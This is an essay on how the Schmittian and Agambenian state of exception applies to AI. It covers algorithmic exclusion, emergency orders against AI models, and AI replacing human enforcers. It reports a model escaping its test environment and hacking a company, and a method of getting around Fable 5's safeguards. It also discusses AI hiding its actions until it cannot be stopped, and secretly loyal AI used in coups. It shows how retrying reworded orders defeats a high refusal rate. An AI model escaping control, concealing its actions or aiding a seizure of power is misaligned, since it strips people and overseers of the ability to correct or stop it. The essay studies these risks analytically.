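# How well the state of exception, as Schmitt and Agamben describe it, fits advanced AI

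## What Schmitt and Agamben argued, and how it came to be applied to AI

A state of exception is a situation in which those in power suspend ordinary law in the name of preserving the political order. A state of emergency, by contrast, is a legal status that a government declares under rules laid down in advance to gain temporary extra powers. The German jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) built a theory of sovereignty on the state of exception in the early 1920s. He doubted that rules written in advance could hold in a real crisis, though his liberal critics think they can. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben revived the idea after the attacks of September 11, 2001, as an account of how modern states govern from day to day. Writers on technology took it up in the 2010s, and it has since acquired at least three meanings in arguments about AI.

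### Schmitt: who decides

Schmitt's *Political Theology* (1922) opens with "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." The sovereign decides both whether an extreme emergency exists and what must be done to end it.

Schmitt's argument starts from the premise that a legal rule describes a class of cases in advance. Nobody can describe in advance an emergency that threatens the state itself, or list the measures that would end it, so a constitution can at most name the person who will act. No rule determines what that person then decides. Schmitt adds that rules only work in normal conditions. Contract law, for example, presupposes open courts, working police and people who mostly expect each other to comply. He writes that there is "no norm that is applicable to chaos". Somebody therefore has to judge whether conditions are normal enough for the law to apply, and Schmitt concludes that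 every legal order rests on a decision rather than on a norm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* sets out an obvious reply. Legal systems contain rules about who decides as well as rules about what to decide. A constitution can say who interprets each statute and who declares an emergency, so someone can have the final say without being a sovereign above the law. Schmitt answered that such a rule picks the person but leaves the content of the decision open. He added that the law need not name anyone, as long as some person or body can in fact suspend the law and make the suspension effective. But the entry points out that many Western democracies seem to contain nobody who could do this, and they plainly have legal orders. The theory therefore fails as an account of what any legal system needs in order to exist, and can be defended only as a claim about what makes a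 legal order legitimate.

People who borrow the theory tend to leave out two details. First, Schmitt argues in *Political Theology* that an ordinary police measure or emergency decree is not necessarily an exception, because an exception requires authority that is unlimited in principle and, with it, the suspension of the entire existing order. Second, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the sovereign's decision needs the backing of a sufficiently large and powerful part of society, since nobody could carry it out otherwise.

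A year earlier, in *Dictatorship* (1921), Schmitt had separated two kinds of emergency rule. A commissarial dictator holds a delegated, temporary power to set the law aside in order to save the existing constitution. A sovereign dictator sets the law aside in order to found a new constitution, and claims to act for the people while doing so. Schmitt's model for this second kind was the revolutionary governments of France. He classed the German president's emergency powers under the Weimar constitution as commissarial, which meant the president could suspend the constitution but not abolish it. The two kinds may be impossible to tell apart at the start of a crisis, before it is clear whether the old order will be restored.

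Schmitt sided with the Nazis from 1933, defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial and helped to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. Scholars still dispute how far his earlier theory led him to Nazism.

### Agamben: the exception as routine

Schmitt treats the exception as rare, but Agamben, in *State of Exception* (2003), describes it as the "dominant paradigm of government". For Agamben, a state of exception can exist without being declared. His historical example is the decree of February 28, 1933, which suspended the civil liberties in the Weimar constitution. Hitler's government never revoked it, so in legal terms the whole Third Reich was a state of exception that lasted twelve years. Agamben also includes a milder practice, in which democratic governments legislate by decree and parliaments approve the decrees afterwards.

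Agamben argues that in a state of exception the official norm remains valid but has no effect, while acts that are not laws bind as laws normally do, without any statute behind them. He calls the binding power of these acts "force of law without law."

The state of exception reduces the people subject to it to bare life, Agamben's term for people who are still subject to power but no longer protected by law. He relies on the example of President George W. Bush's order of November 13, 2001, which allowed indefinite detention and military tribunals for non-citizens suspected of terrorism. The Patriot Act, passed the previous month, had at least required the government to charge or expel such a person within seven days. The prisoners at Guantánamo Bay were neither prisoners of war nor accused of a crime. Agamben compared their position with that of Jews in the Nazi camps, which caused an uproar.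 *Agamben, Hegel, and the State of Exception* explains that he was comparing the legal form of their detention, in a place where the rule of law does not apply, and was not equating the atrocities.

Schmitt wanted to keep the exception tied to law, as a temporary device for restoring the conditions in which norms apply. Agamben replies that this cannot work once the exception has become the rule, because there is no normal situation left to restore. He sides with the critic Walter Benjamin, who had written that for the oppressed the state of exception is the rule. Agamben therefore focuses less on the person who decides and more on the lawless space and the people stuck in it. His account was much easier to apply to software because it hardly needs a sovereign.

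### The liberal alternative

Liberal constitutionalists hold that law can and should govern emergencies, through limits, time bounds and review. The precedent they usually cite is the Roman dictatorship. The Senate proposed that a dictator be appointed, a consul chose him but could not choose himself, and the term ended after six months with no renewal. Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, and none overstayed. The American constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed a modern equivalent in 2004. The executive could act alone for a week, or two at most if the legislature had to be recalled. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Each further two months would need a larger majority, first 60 per cent, then 70, then 80 for every later extension. Opposition members would hold the majority on the oversight committees and see all the documents.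 As the threshold rises, a smaller minority can end the emergency, and an executive who knows this has a reason to use the powers sparingly.

On the liberal view, Schmitt is right that nobody can foresee what an emergency will require, but it does not follow that authority must be unlimited. Law can leave the measures open and still fix who may take them, for how long, and who can stop them. International law works in a similar way. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues, 2020) lists the conditions under which a state may depart from the main civil rights treaty: a threat to the life of the nation, an official proclamation, measures no wider than strictly required, no breach of other international obligations, and no discrimination based solely on grounds such as race or religion. Even when these conditions are met, the state may not suspend certain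 rights.

Schmitt had already answered this in 1922, arguing that limits of this kind make the question of sovereignty less pressing but do not remove it. Guantánamo gives some support to both sides. In June 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that the detainees could challenge their detention. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote, in a passage that *The Sovereign Exception* (Gullì 2009) quotes, that the laws and constitution "remain in force, in extraordinary times". The law did come back, but only after more than six years. Ackerman designed his scheme for terrorist attacks, which can kill many people but cannot replace the existing government with a rival one. Whether an AI emergency would also leave legislatures and courts in place is a separate question.

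### Three things people mean when they apply it to AI

The state of exception applies most literally when a government claims extraordinary powers because of an AI danger. It might take control of a company's computers or shut down data centres without statutory authority. This is close to Schmitt's account because it involves an identifiable authority, an alleged emergency and a claim to act outside ordinary law.

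Other writers draw on Agamben to discuss automated systems that treat people as if they were outside the law, even though no one has declared an emergency.

The idea can also describe a change in who holds power, in which an AI system, or the person or company that owns it, becomes the one who decides. If an owner is in charge, this is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power using AI systems where it once needed many people. If no human is in charge, it is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Schmitt's theory can apply to an owner without public office, because it defines the sovereign by who can in fact suspend the law, not who is entitled to. Gullì notices an ambiguity about whether the sovereign can decide because he already holds power or becomes sovereign by deciding. On the second reading, a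 company could become sovereign simply by acting successfully in a crisis. A machine fits the theory less well. George Schwab, in his introduction to *Political Theology*, stresses that Schmitt wanted to restore a personal element to sovereignty, against theories in which impersonal rules govern. An AI system that runs a state by optimising some target resembles the impersonal administration Schmitt disliked at least as much as it resembles his sovereign.

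### Exclusion by algorithm

Dan McQuillan's *Algorithmic States of Exception* (2015) makes the fullest early case for applying Agamben's state of exception to AI. McQuillan wrote shortly after Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance, but his criticism extended beyond spy agencies to the ordinary business practice of collecting data on everyone and predicting what they will do.

He begins with databases. Older ones stored facts in fixed tables, so their designers had to decide in advance what questions to ask. Newer ones can hold messy data of any kind, and users can ask new questions at any time. Data mining then looks for patterns in the data, and machine learning uses those patterns to make predictions about new people. These predictions rest on correlation, and some will be wrong. The pattern behind any one of them may be too complex for a human to follow, even with all the data.

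Such predictions become a problem when officials use them to restrict what a person can do. McQuillan's main example is the no-fly list, in which a US government centre names people who may not board an aircraft. People usually find out at the airport that they are on it. If they ask why, they get evasive legal answers, and they can only learn whether they have been removed by trying to fly again. In Chicago, an algorithmic analysis used arrest records, drug offences and known associates to produce a "heat list" of 420 people judged likely to be involved in a shooting. A police commander visited them to warn them in person, and at least one man feared that his neighbours would think he was an informer. When critics accused the police of targeting the black community, officials cited the mathematics behind the list in response.

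McQuillan links these cases to Agamben. A person is excluded without reasons or appeal, on a standard of evidence that no court would accept, and the prediction has the force of law although it is not law. McQuillan calls the result "continuous partial states of exception". He finds the same pattern in Facebook accounts closed without explanation and in the database of terrorism suspects behind American drone strikes. He concludes that privacy and data protection law may be useful as a tactic but is futile as a strategy, because a state of exception "erases the possibility of legal regulation".

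McQuillan (2022), in *Deep Learning and Human Disposability*, restates the argument for AI and adds a graver warning, that algorithms could produce a "virtual camp" anywhere. One new example is NarxCare, an American system that scores patients for their risk of misusing opioids. It has counted prescriptions for sick pets as their owners', and hospitals have refused painkillers to people in serious pain. Matthew Martin later located the exception in the technology itself, arguing that the technical properties of security algorithms carry exceptions throughout their design. Martin focuses on "ground truth", the labelled data that developers treat as correct when they train and check a model. A system that treats those labels as reality will reproduce the relations of domination already in them, though Martin, unlike McQuillan in his bleaker passages, allows that machine learning could serve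 liberation.

These are real wrongs, but the concept fits them badly. None is an exception by Schmitt's standard, because nobody decides that normal conditions have ended, and the constitution stays in force while the list operates. If anything, the NarxCare case involves too much law, since many US states require doctors and pharmacists to use such databases or face professional sanctions. Facebook's users lack a right of appeal, but by McQuillan's account the law never gave them one. McQuillan himself writes of consequences "unaddressed in law", which describes a gap that a legislature can fill.

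Agamben's looser standard fits better, at least for the no-fly list, because the right to a fair hearing remains law but doesn't help the passenger at the gate. It fits the drone database even better. But the 420 people in Chicago kept their access to courts and lawyers, so calling them "bare life" makes the term meaningless. Gullì similarly argues that if every individual is exceptional, as the philosopher Leibniz held, the exception loses its meaning.

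Stretching Agamben's concept this way matters because McQuillan's most drastic conclusion depends on it. Legal remedies are pointless if algorithmic exclusion is a space without law, but if it is arbitrary administration under existing law, the remedies to try are a duty to give reasons, a right of appeal and a ban on acting on unexplained scores. McQuillan also has a stronger argument that does not need Agamben, which is that hidden inference makes it impossible to weigh evidence openly. Agamben's "force of law without law" does apply in a narrow sense, when officials treat a score as binding although no statute gave it that effect.

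The better test of the analogy is therefore a crisis in which a government, or an owner of AI systems who displaces it, claims the power to set the law aside. Such a claim needs an event that people can recognise as an emergency and that somebody could later declare over. It also needs enforcement, which has always depended on soldiers, police and officials willing to obey. Finally, someone has to persuade others that the danger is grave enough, and critics who have read Agamben will suspect that the danger is only a pretext for taking power.

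## Whether AI emergencies resemble wars and pandemics

Most thinking about emergency powers is based on wars and, since 2020, pandemics. An invasion or a wave of deaths is hard to dispute, the government can say what it wants people to do, and people expect the restrictions to end when the danger passes. Only some AI emergencies would share these features.

### Four kinds of AI emergency

Someone could use AI to attack power grids or banks. A developer could lose control of a system. A government could treat a rival state's progress in AI as an emergency. Or many smaller harms, such as fraud, surveillance and false information, could gradually weaken a society.

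| Emergency | Onset | Visibility of the threat | Who has the knowledge and the off switch | What the measures ask of the public | What would count as the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | Usually an attack or a declaration | High | Governments and armies; no off switch | Military service, taxes, censorship | Surrender, ceasefire or treaty |
| Pandemic | Weeks of rising cases | Low for each infection, high for deaths | Health agencies and laboratories; no off switch | Staying at home, testing, vaccination | Falling deaths, or a decision to live with the disease |
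| AI-run cyberattack | Minutes or hours | High for the damage, low for the attacker | Companies and security agencies, which can disconnect systems | Monitoring of networks and payments | Working systems, although the attacker may return |
| Loss of control | Possibly sudden | Possibly low outside the developer | The developer, while no copies exist elsewhere | Going without an AI service | Evidence that no copy is still running |
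| Race with a rival state | Years | Low, because both sides keep secrets | Two governments and their companies; neither can stop the other | Spending, secrecy, fewer checks | An agreement that both sides can verify, or one side's victory |
| Slow accumulation of harm | Years | High for each harm, low for the total | Many companies and agencies; no single off switch | Ordinary regulation | No clear end |

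An AI-run cyberattack comes closest to a war, because it involves an enemy and visible damage. A race with a rival state is more like the Cold War, which no battle could settle. Slow accumulation is more like climate change than a war or a pandemic.

Loss of control resembles the first days of an epidemic, when containment is easy but delay makes it much harder. But scientists in many countries can study a virus, while an AI model's developer may be the only one able to examine it. In July 2026 an OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its sealed test environment and hacked a technology start-up, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Two members of Congress, one from each party, responded with a bill. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down their most advanced models after a catastrophic incident, according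 to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

The biggest difference between an AI emergency and a war or pandemic is that a company can turn off a model within hours, if the model runs only on computers the company controls. The company loses this ability once someone else has the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy.

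Turning off a model also requires much less of the public than a lockdown does. A lockdown fails unless millions of people obey it, and it disrupts their lives every day, so they have a reason to demand its end. People who lose an AI service may be annoyed, and people whose network traffic a government monitors may never find out. Measures against AI dangers could therefore last longer because fewer people mind them.

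### Dangers that come too slowly or too fast

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) describes two ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event, typically one in which an AI system far more capable than people pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and surveillance. These weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock sets off irreversible failures that spread from one system to the next.

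Schmitt's theory depends on a moment when someone can decide that normal conditions have ended and still do something about it. Accumulative risks offer no such moment early on, when action would help most, because none of the early harms threatens the state. The final shock may look like an emergency, but by then most of the damage is done, and measures aimed at the shock would not fix the underlying weakness. A government that declared an exception earlier would have to maintain it for years across much of ordinary economic and political life, which is the kind of permanent exception Agamben warns about.

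Decisive risks can also leave no moment for a decision, because an AI system might hide what it is doing until people can no longer stop it. The state of exception therefore fits only AI dangers that give a clear warning while people can still act, such as a serious cyberattack or a loss of control that someone notices early. An accumulative process could also produce several such crises along the way, each serious enough for a government to claim new powers.

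### Whether the emergency would ever end

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on presidential power, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI would remove the main limit on emergency powers. Alan Rozenshtein is an American law professor who used to work on national security at the Justice Department. He points out that presidents use both powers they claim under the Constitution and powers Congress has delegated to them, and that courts usually defer when a president invokes national security. In his view, the main limit was that emergencies were rare and came to an end. He argues that because AI gives attackers an advantage over defenders, the threat would never subside and would continue to justify the powers.

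Rozenshtein's example is a foreign attack on the power grid, banks or water treatment. Within hours the president invokes several emergency laws, and AI systems start to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but nobody dismantles the monitoring, and each new emergency adds to it. The president's AI systems might eventually judge what counts as an emergency. He adds that competition with China could become a permanent emergency without any attack.

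Only some past emergencies have ended. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after its committees found that one emergency or another had been in force for over four decades. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that declarations under the act lapse after a year by default, but presidents renew them. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) shows current renewals for at least 44 emergencies. Some newer ones have not yet come up for renewal, and The Preamble's title gives the total as 48. The oldest dates from November 1979, during the Iranian hostage crisis. The emergency that President Bush declared three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, is also still in force, whereas Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, after three years.

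Rozenshtein knows this and mentions more than forty continuing emergencies. His argument works better as a claim about crises than about their legal status, because wars ended and the pressure for drastic measures fell even when the emergency declarations stayed in force. Most of the standing emergencies are also narrow. They freeze the property of particular foreigners or restrict trade with particular countries, and Goitein, in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, notes that presidents have long used the main sanctions law as a routine tool of foreign policy. Dozens of such emergencies are weak evidence that mass monitoring at home would last as long, but they do show that emergencies are easy to keep in force. A declaration can also unlock broader powers under any of 137 statutory provisions, including some for shutting down or taking over communications facilities.

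Courts defer less than the lecture suggests. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the global tariffs that President Trump had imposed under emergency law, and it had earlier blocked President Biden's use of emergency powers to forgive student debt. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) explains that in both cases the Court decided Congress had not granted the power in question. Judges are much less willing to decide whether an emergency is real. Nearly 100 statutory powers have no meaningful condition beyond the declaration of an emergency, so a president who used one of them would face little review. Congress can end a declaration over the president's objection only with two-thirds majorities.

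Rozenshtein's premise that AI favours attackers is also open to doubt, because he gives little evidence that the advantage would last. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws in their own software, and the threat could shrink if they do so quickly enough. His case for a permanent emergency therefore depends partly on a forecast about cybersecurity that nobody can yet confirm or refute.

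Emergencies may also damage democracy even if they end. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if the risk in a normal year were 4 per cent, it would rise to 7 per cent. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of countries and the same years but put the increase at 59 per cent, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the method of analysis.

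Cause and effect are harder to establish. Leaders who already want to weaken democracy have more reason to declare emergencies, and a war or a wave of unrest could produce both the declaration and the decline. Lührmann and Rooney accept part of this when they compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. In March 2020, for example, Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely, as V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* recounts, but Hungarian democracy had already been declining for years.

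Formal declarations are also an imperfect measure of emergency rule. The Israel Democracy Institute examined five stable democracies that later became more autocratic and found that their governments had also used powers that worked like emergency powers but did not have that legal status. Because all five countries declined, the study cannot show how often such powers lead to decline. It does suggest that counting declarations would miss some cases that matter for AI.

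### When prevention destroys the evidence

A government that used its powers well and prevented an AI catastrophe would struggle to show that it had been right to act, as Slate (2023) points out in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*. Older theories of crisis government allow leaders to break the rules to stop a threat that is already present, and rely on the public to approve afterwards. The public can do this only if it saw the threat. When a government averts a forecast disaster, citizens never see the event that would have justified its powers, so they cannot easily tell whether the danger was real or made up. Slate draws on the Talmud's discussion of how to prevent a civilisation-scale catastrophe to develop a theory of legitimate action based on foresight.

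The paradox is less severe for pandemics. A disease usually kills people in some places before it spreads to others, and researchers can compare countries that responded in different ways. They can't make such comparisons for an existential catastrophe, because there is only one world to observe and nobody could learn from the failure.

Some evidence of the danger from AI, however, can be gathered even when prevention succeeds. Researchers can test in a sealed environment whether a model can break into a network, even if no one ever releases it. A positive result would show that the model was capable of harm, but not that a catastrophe would have followed. It would also persuade people only if someone other than the developer and the government could check it. Slate's paradox is therefore a reason to require officials to show their evidence to an independent reviewer before they act or very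 soon afterwards. Liberal constitutionalists would ask for much the same requirement for other reasons.

### The order of June 12, 2026

The closest thing so far to an emergency order against an AI model came from the US Commerce Department. On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners who used it to defend computer systems. On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the department barring all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from both versions. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had about ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both off for everyone.

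Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter, relied on two existing powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies them as a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs an export licence. The regulation applies when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that Lutnick gave this risk as the reason. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

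The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how much this mattered. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later reported that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the one piece of attack code in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others could repeat the test, so the evidence was not hidden in the way Slate's paradox describes.

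Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Four members of Congress from both parties had already sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what criteria he had applied, whether he had bypassed a process the statute requires, and who would decide whether access could resume.

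Lutnick exempted some trusted American organisations from the Mythos 5 restriction on June 26 and withdrew the whole order on June 30, eighteen days after issuing it. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and a share of its computing power for testing and research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials.

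*The Captured Exception*, a newsletter essay, gives the fullest Schmittian reading of the affair. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing advanced models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The essay treats the two documents as a single strategy, in which the government declined to write a general rule, kept its freedom to decide each case, and used that freedom against one company while its competitors carried on. It concludes, "The exception has become the system," and applies Agamben's phrase "force of law without law" to the letter. It also points to the history of the export rules. When the old export statute lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls in force by declaring an emergency and renewing it every year. Congress passed a permanent statute in 2018, but the president renewed the emergency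 again in August 2025, according to the Brennan Center's list.

This history supports Agamben, but the letter does not fit Schmitt's account. Lutnick declared no emergency and claimed no unlimited authority. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, his department fairly regularly sends this kind of letter to companies that export semiconductors. The constitution remained in force, the courts operated as usual, and one of Anthropic's customers sued the government within two weeks.

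The order may still have been unlawful. The department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely does not count as an export, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the emergency powers the government left unused would have been an even weaker basis for the order, partly because they exempt "informational materials". A declared emergency would probably have given Lutnick less authority over Fable 5 than ordinary export law did, which is a difficulty for the view that dangerous power lies only in the suspension of law.

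*The Captured Exception* makes a better case when it uses the legal philosopher Lon Fuller instead of Schmitt. Fuller held that commands no longer count as law if they are secret, aimed at individuals, impossible to obey or inconsistent with the announced rules. The letter had most of these faults. They are faults in how a vague statute was used, and Congress could correct them with published standards, a deadline and a right of appeal.

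The quick reversal supports the liberal side less than it appears to, because the official who imposed the order also lifted it, on terms he did not fully explain. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary system. The order ended in June, but Anthropic's promises and the government's new claim of authority remained, which partly confirms Rozenshtein's prediction that measures outlast the crisis.

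China plans to handle AI emergencies through phases of response set out in advance. Because the response would follow rules, it would be a state of emergency rather than a state of exception.

A company can also make the decision without a government order. A developer that halted its own training after a model escaped a test would not be acting as a sovereign, because it would suspend only its own work. But it would judge for itself when normal conditions had ended and when they had returned, and a government that wanted to check either judgement would depend heavily on the developer for the facts.

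## What changes when emergency rule needs no human enforcers

The Commerce Department's order of June 12 worked because Anthropic obeyed it. Most emergency orders take effect only if enforcers such as soldiers, police and officials obey them. Schmitt's sovereign has to make the suspension of law effective, but Schmitt and Agamben say little about the people who carry it out. If AI systems could do their work, a ruler could suspend the law without persuading anyone to cooperate.

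### Arendt on why tyrants need supporters

In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an early version of *On Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt separated power from violence. Power comes from people acting together, so it always needs numbers, while violence relies on weapons and can, up to a point, do without numbers. Governments have always had far better weapons than their citizens, yet revolutions sometimes succeed, because the advantage lasts only while soldiers and police are prepared to use the weapons. During the Hungarian revolution, the arms changed hands within hours. During the French student revolt of 1968, President Charles de Gaulle left Paris to see his generals and made concessions to get their support. Arendt remarked that he could have stayed in Paris if commands had been enough.

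Arendt held that no government has ever rested on violence alone. A totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, and slave owners, who were outnumbered by their slaves, needed one another. She allowed that one development, robot soldiers, could change this. They would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. She also quoted a forecast that such machines would make human soldiers obsolete within "a very few years". More than half a century later they have not, which is a reason to be cautious about similar forecasts now.

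Arendt did not think enforcers are usually decent. She expected Gandhi's non-violent campaign would have ended in massacre if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of Britain. A ruler needs enough supporters, but they can be as cruel as he is. Enforcers are also more likely to balk at hurting people like themselves than at hurting outsiders. The guards at Guantánamo did their jobs, so the need for enforcers probably never gave much protection to the people Agamben had in mind when he wrote about bare life.

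### South Korea, December 2024

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. His decree banned political activity, including that of the National Assembly, and soldiers and police surrounded the Assembly building. Under the constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it, so much depended on whether the lawmakers could meet. They broke through the blockade and voted to end martial law, and Yoon's cabinet lifted it within hours (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

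South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon from office in April 2025. It found that his martial law decree had no legal grounds, that he had not followed required procedures, and that he had ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of the National Assembly. The judges credited the Assembly's quick vote to lift martial law to the citizens who resisted and to the soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

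The soldiers' reluctance to obey therefore mattered a good deal, but mostly because it gave lawmakers time to reach the building in the middle of the night, with help from a crowd. The constitution let the lawmakers end the emergency by majority vote, and the cabinet accepted the result. Without that power, the soldiers' hesitation might only have delayed the outcome.

Soldiers faltered when ordered to act in public against their own parliament, but other enforcers did obey Yoon. In October 2024 the military had flown drones to Pyongyang, the North Korean capital. An appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years in prison for this on December 4, 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) explains that the flights were meant to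 provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. People can refuse an order on principle only if they recognise what it is for, and the flights may have looked to a drone crew like an ordinary military operation. Weeks after parliament impeached Yoon, his presidential security forces also resisted investigators who came to arrest him.

By Schmitt's test, Yoon was not sovereign, because he declared an exception but could not enforce it. The drone flights suggest why a ruler who depends on enforcers needs a believable emergency. Yoon had to persuade people that the danger was real, and he was willing to provoke North Korea to do it.

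The courts have since punished several people who helped Yoon. In the drone case, the former defence minister was sentenced to 23 years in prison and the former head of military counterintelligence to 10. Yoon received a life sentence for insurrection in February 2026. The appeal court will rule on his case on January 26, 2027, and prosecutors have asked for the death penalty, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). A Korean officer who receives a similar order will have these sentences in mind, whereas a machine has no career or freedom to lose.

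### How AI could replace the enforcers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out three ways AI could help a small group seize power. First, AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be openly loyal to one leader. Second, they could appear to serve the state while being secretly loyal to someone, such as the head of the company that built them. Third, a few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. All three depend on AI that outperforms top human experts in these fields, and the first two also require governments or armies to deploy it widely.

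Open loyalty matters most for emergency rule, because a leader could get it without planning a coup. In one scenario in Forethought's report, tension with a rival power leads a military to buy robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some situations. The report adds that a war, a pandemic or political unrest could lead a government to deploy AI quickly under emergency powers, with little oversight. The robots would not have to replace the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

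Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a plot. They argue that the security forces tie a government to its people in two ways. If a government mistreats the forces, or the part of the population they come from, the forces may revolt or refuse to defend it. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders. AI would weaken both ties, and better surveillance might let a government stop protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because it is cheaper, gives them more control and helps them keep up with rival states. A minister who automated the police to save money could therefore remove a check on every later government.

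A government that needs no human enforcers has been compared to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and can therefore ignore their citizens more easily. The comparison supports the general idea that governments respond to the people they need. But oil states still need human police, so they cannot show what happens when a government needs almost nobody.

Partial automation could matter well before human enforcers become unnecessary. If ten commanders directed a large force of machines, a ruler would need ten people to agree instead of thousands, and could choose those ten carefully.

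### A made-up example

Suppose, as an illustration rather than an estimate, that a plan to close a parliament needs 100 officers to obey, and each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. If copies of one AI model with the same 2 per cent chance of refusing do all 100 jobs, they in effect make a single decision, and the plan succeeds 98 per cent of the time.

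| Who carries out the plan | Chance that each one refuses | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 officers, all of them necessary | 2% | 13% |
| 100 officers, when the plan can survive five refusals | 2% | 98% |
| One AI model doing all 100 jobs | 2% | 98% |
| One AI model designed to refuse unlawful orders | 98% | 2% |
| One AI model that is harder to predict | 50% | 50% |
| Five AI models from separate suppliers, all of them necessary | 50% | 3% |

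A single model that reliably refuses unlawful orders is a better safeguard than 100 slightly reluctant officers. The officers have the advantage of being many and independent, but they lose much of it if plotters can replace the few who refuse. Using several different models can restore some independence, although models trained on similar data may fail in similar ways.

Real officers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. One refusal can encourage others to refuse, and fear can spread in the same way. A plotter also cannot safely rehearse with officers, because one who hears the plan may report it, whereas someone with private access to a model could reword the order and try again. If the model refused 98 per cent of the time and each attempt were independent, 35 attempts would give slightly better than even odds that it complied at least once. A high refusal rate therefore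 gives much less protection if nobody else can see the attempts.

### AI that follows the law

Forethought recommends that developers build AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that independent groups test whether the systems do so. It also recommends that militaries buy AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person directs enough of it to seize power. These measures would build the liberal constitutionalist answer to Schmitt into the AI systems that would enforce emergency rule.

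A coup often begins with a dispute about what the law is. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that Yoon had done so without legal grounds. A machine outside the Assembly that night would have had to decide that question at once. Forethought raises the general problem that a system may lack the context to judge an order, or may receive it when authorities disagree about what is legal. Military leaders could also use AI to help write justifications that the system would accept.

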